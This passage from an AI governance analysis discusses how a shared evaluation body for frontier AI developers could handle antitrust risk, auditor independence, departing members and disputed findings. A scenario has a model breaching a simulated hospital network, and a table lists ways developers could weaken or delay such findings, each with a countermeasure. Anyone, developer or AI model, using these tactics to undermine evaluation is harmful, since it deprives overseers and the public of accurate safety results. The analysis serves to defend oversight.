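American competition (antitrust) law generally allows rivals to cooperate on safety but restricts agreements to hold back their products. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* uses the sharing of information about cyberattacks as a model for AI. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that rivals could usually share technical details of threats and defences without antitrust problems. That policy did not cover prices, output, customers or business plans.

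An evaluation body would handle both kinds of information every day.

| Information | Risk if rivals share it | A rule for the body |
|---|---|---|
| A method of breaking a model's safeguards | Usually lower | Tell affected members quickly |
| Incidents and malicious uses | Usually lower | Share the facts, without sales or customer data |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Higher | Keep within the test team and the model's developer |
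| Release dates and the test calendar | Higher | Staff only |
| Spending on training | Higher | Staff only, and only where a rule depends on it |

If developers share models 30 days before release, anyone who knows when a rival's test starts can guess when its product will come out. A detailed budget could reveal the same thing, so directors from member firms should see only yearly totals.

It is less clear what the members may decide together. If three rivals agree not to release a model until their own body has passed it, they come close to agreeing on when to launch products. Having the body publish its findings and letting each company decide alone would be legally safer, but would do less to stop a dangerous release. Technical standards also carry some risk, because members could write a test that suits their own models and shuts out smaller developers.

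The FTC and DOJ have not settled these questions. National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for comments on new ones in February 2026. Lawfare published an argument that cautious companies may avoid cooperating on safety if they merely think enforcers might act.

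Some officials suspect the companies of wanting more protection than they need. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The Authority could use the department's business-review process, in which a company describes a plan and asks whether the department would challenge it.

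A favourable answer wouldn't bind anyone else. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. The complaint also claims possible harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case concerns the pace of development, so it doesn't directly threaten shared testing. But it shows why the body should keep minutes and have a lawyer present whenever its members meet.

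State prosecutors can sue too. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that they have asked the federal agencies to look at each arrangement as a whole rather than create fixed safe harbours for sharing information.

Congress could provide firmer protection. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report on a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. One of Bloomberg's sources said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, and Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) also describes that route. OpenAI has said it doesn't need a waiver for its current safety talks. But Thomas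 wants an exemption for coordination on safety, and suggests that the president could grant one to a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act before Congress acts. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether companies that coordinate the rollout of new capabilities need special protection.

The proposed exemption covers information about threats, which is already safer to share. It wouldn't clearly protect exchanges of ordinary test scores or release dates, so the body would still need barriers between its members.

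### How state and federal bills treat auditors

A law could also decide whether an auditor counts as independent. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would probably exclude the Standards Authority. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. Under Representative Trahan's revision, a state such as Illinois, where SB 315 deals with frontier AI, could set stricter rules than Congress on who may audit a developer.

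A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and withdraw approval from one that lost its independence from the AI industry. Because the test was independence from the industry as a whole, an organisation funded equally by three rival firms could still have lost approval. Under AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, auditors would enrol with the state, and people could report misconduct by an enrolled auditor. This would give insiders somewhere to complain, but it works only if somebody notices the misconduct and is willing to report it.

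A shared body could benefit if an outside authority reviewed its independence every few years and its own staff could report interference to that authority without going through the board. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision would require audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Few people outside the developers understand that work, so the requirement would increase demand for evaluators with recent industry ties.

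### What a departing member can take

A firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop selling securities to the public. Because a developer can leave a voluntary AI body and carry on as before, its threat to leave is much stronger. Compulsory membership, as in Thomas's design, would remove that threat, but the Authority's founders can't permanently impose membership on themselves.

The body's rules can make leaving slow and expensive. If members have committed money and access for several years, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, a departing member might owe dues until the end of that period and lose its vote when it gives notice. If it kept its vote, it could spend its last months voting on tests it would never take.

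A departing member could recall its loaned engineers, and it could take back its confidential documents once the body had finished any open investigation. The body should keep the test questions, the transcripts, the money the member has already paid, and any software that other members rely on. It should also announce the departure notice at once and list any unfinished tests, so that customers can judge for themselves if a company leaves shortly after receiving a bad result.

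None of this would stop a company determined to leave. A court can order it to pay its remaining dues, but would probably be slower to order it to load a secret model onto a testing system. The other members might also penalize it only lightly, because each of them may want to leave one day.

### One bad result, from test to publication

Suppose a member plans to release a model in 30 days. The body's evaluators find that the model breaks into a simulated hospital network in 8 of 40 attempts. This 20 percent success rate is twice the level at which the member's safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

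The member could have prevented this finding before the test began. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its member firms currently choose when to bring in outside assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what they expect to be most informative. Some of these assessments only repeat the developer's tests or check its reasoning. If the body had agreed to do only that, and the developer had never tried a hospital network, the evaluators might not have tried one either.

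A member can most easily dispute a finding by saying that it couldn't reproduce the result. The Forum warns that models vary from one run to the next and can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so the objection will sometimes be right. But a few failed reruns don't disprove a result. If the true success rate is 20 percent, ten attempts will all fail about 11 percent of the time, while forty will all fail only about once in 7,500 sets of forty. The body should therefore fix the number of repeat runs in advance and carry them out itself while the member watches.

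The evaluators then send the member a draft of the finding. In Thomas's design, a disputed violation goes through a process aimed at settlement, with appeals to the board, the supervisor and finally a federal court. That process is fair for punishing a member, but it would be far too slow for a warning about a model due out in two weeks. The body should publish the finding on a fixed date, with the member's reply beside it, and argue about penalties later.

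| Stage | How a member could stop or weaken the finding | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Get the board to leave hacking out of the programme | Members approve a broad remit for several years, and staff choose the tests |
| Getting the model | Deliver it late, or supply a weaker version | Dates and versions in the contract, and a public note of any refusal |
| Running the test | Limit attempts or time through the shared software | Evaluators control the settings |
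| Confirming the result | Claim that it doesn't repeat | A number of repeat runs fixed in advance |
| Reviewing the draft | Keep sending corrections, or call everything a trade secret | Five working days, and an outside reviewer who rules on cuts |
| Approving the report | Win over one public governor and tie the vote | No board vote on individual findings |
| Publishing | Delay the report until after the release | A publication date set when the test starts |
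| Afterwards | Cut the budget, dismiss the head of testing, or leave | Dues fixed for several years, dismissal only by the independent directors, and long notice |

The government could also stop publication by classifying the details of how the model broke in. Nguyen and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on three levels of disclosure. The public would see a rating, the developer would get the confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see the most dangerous details. Nguyen and colleagues warn that officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. A member might welcome that secrecy, because its customers wouldn't see findings that could alarm them.

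The choice of tests is the hardest stage to protect from members' influence. Evaluators can report that a member delivered its model late or demanded too many cuts, but outsiders cannot tell when the body has left out a test. An inexpensive remedy would be to publish each year the tests that staff proposed and dropped, with the reason for each, omitting only details that would help an attacker or a developer preparing for a future test.
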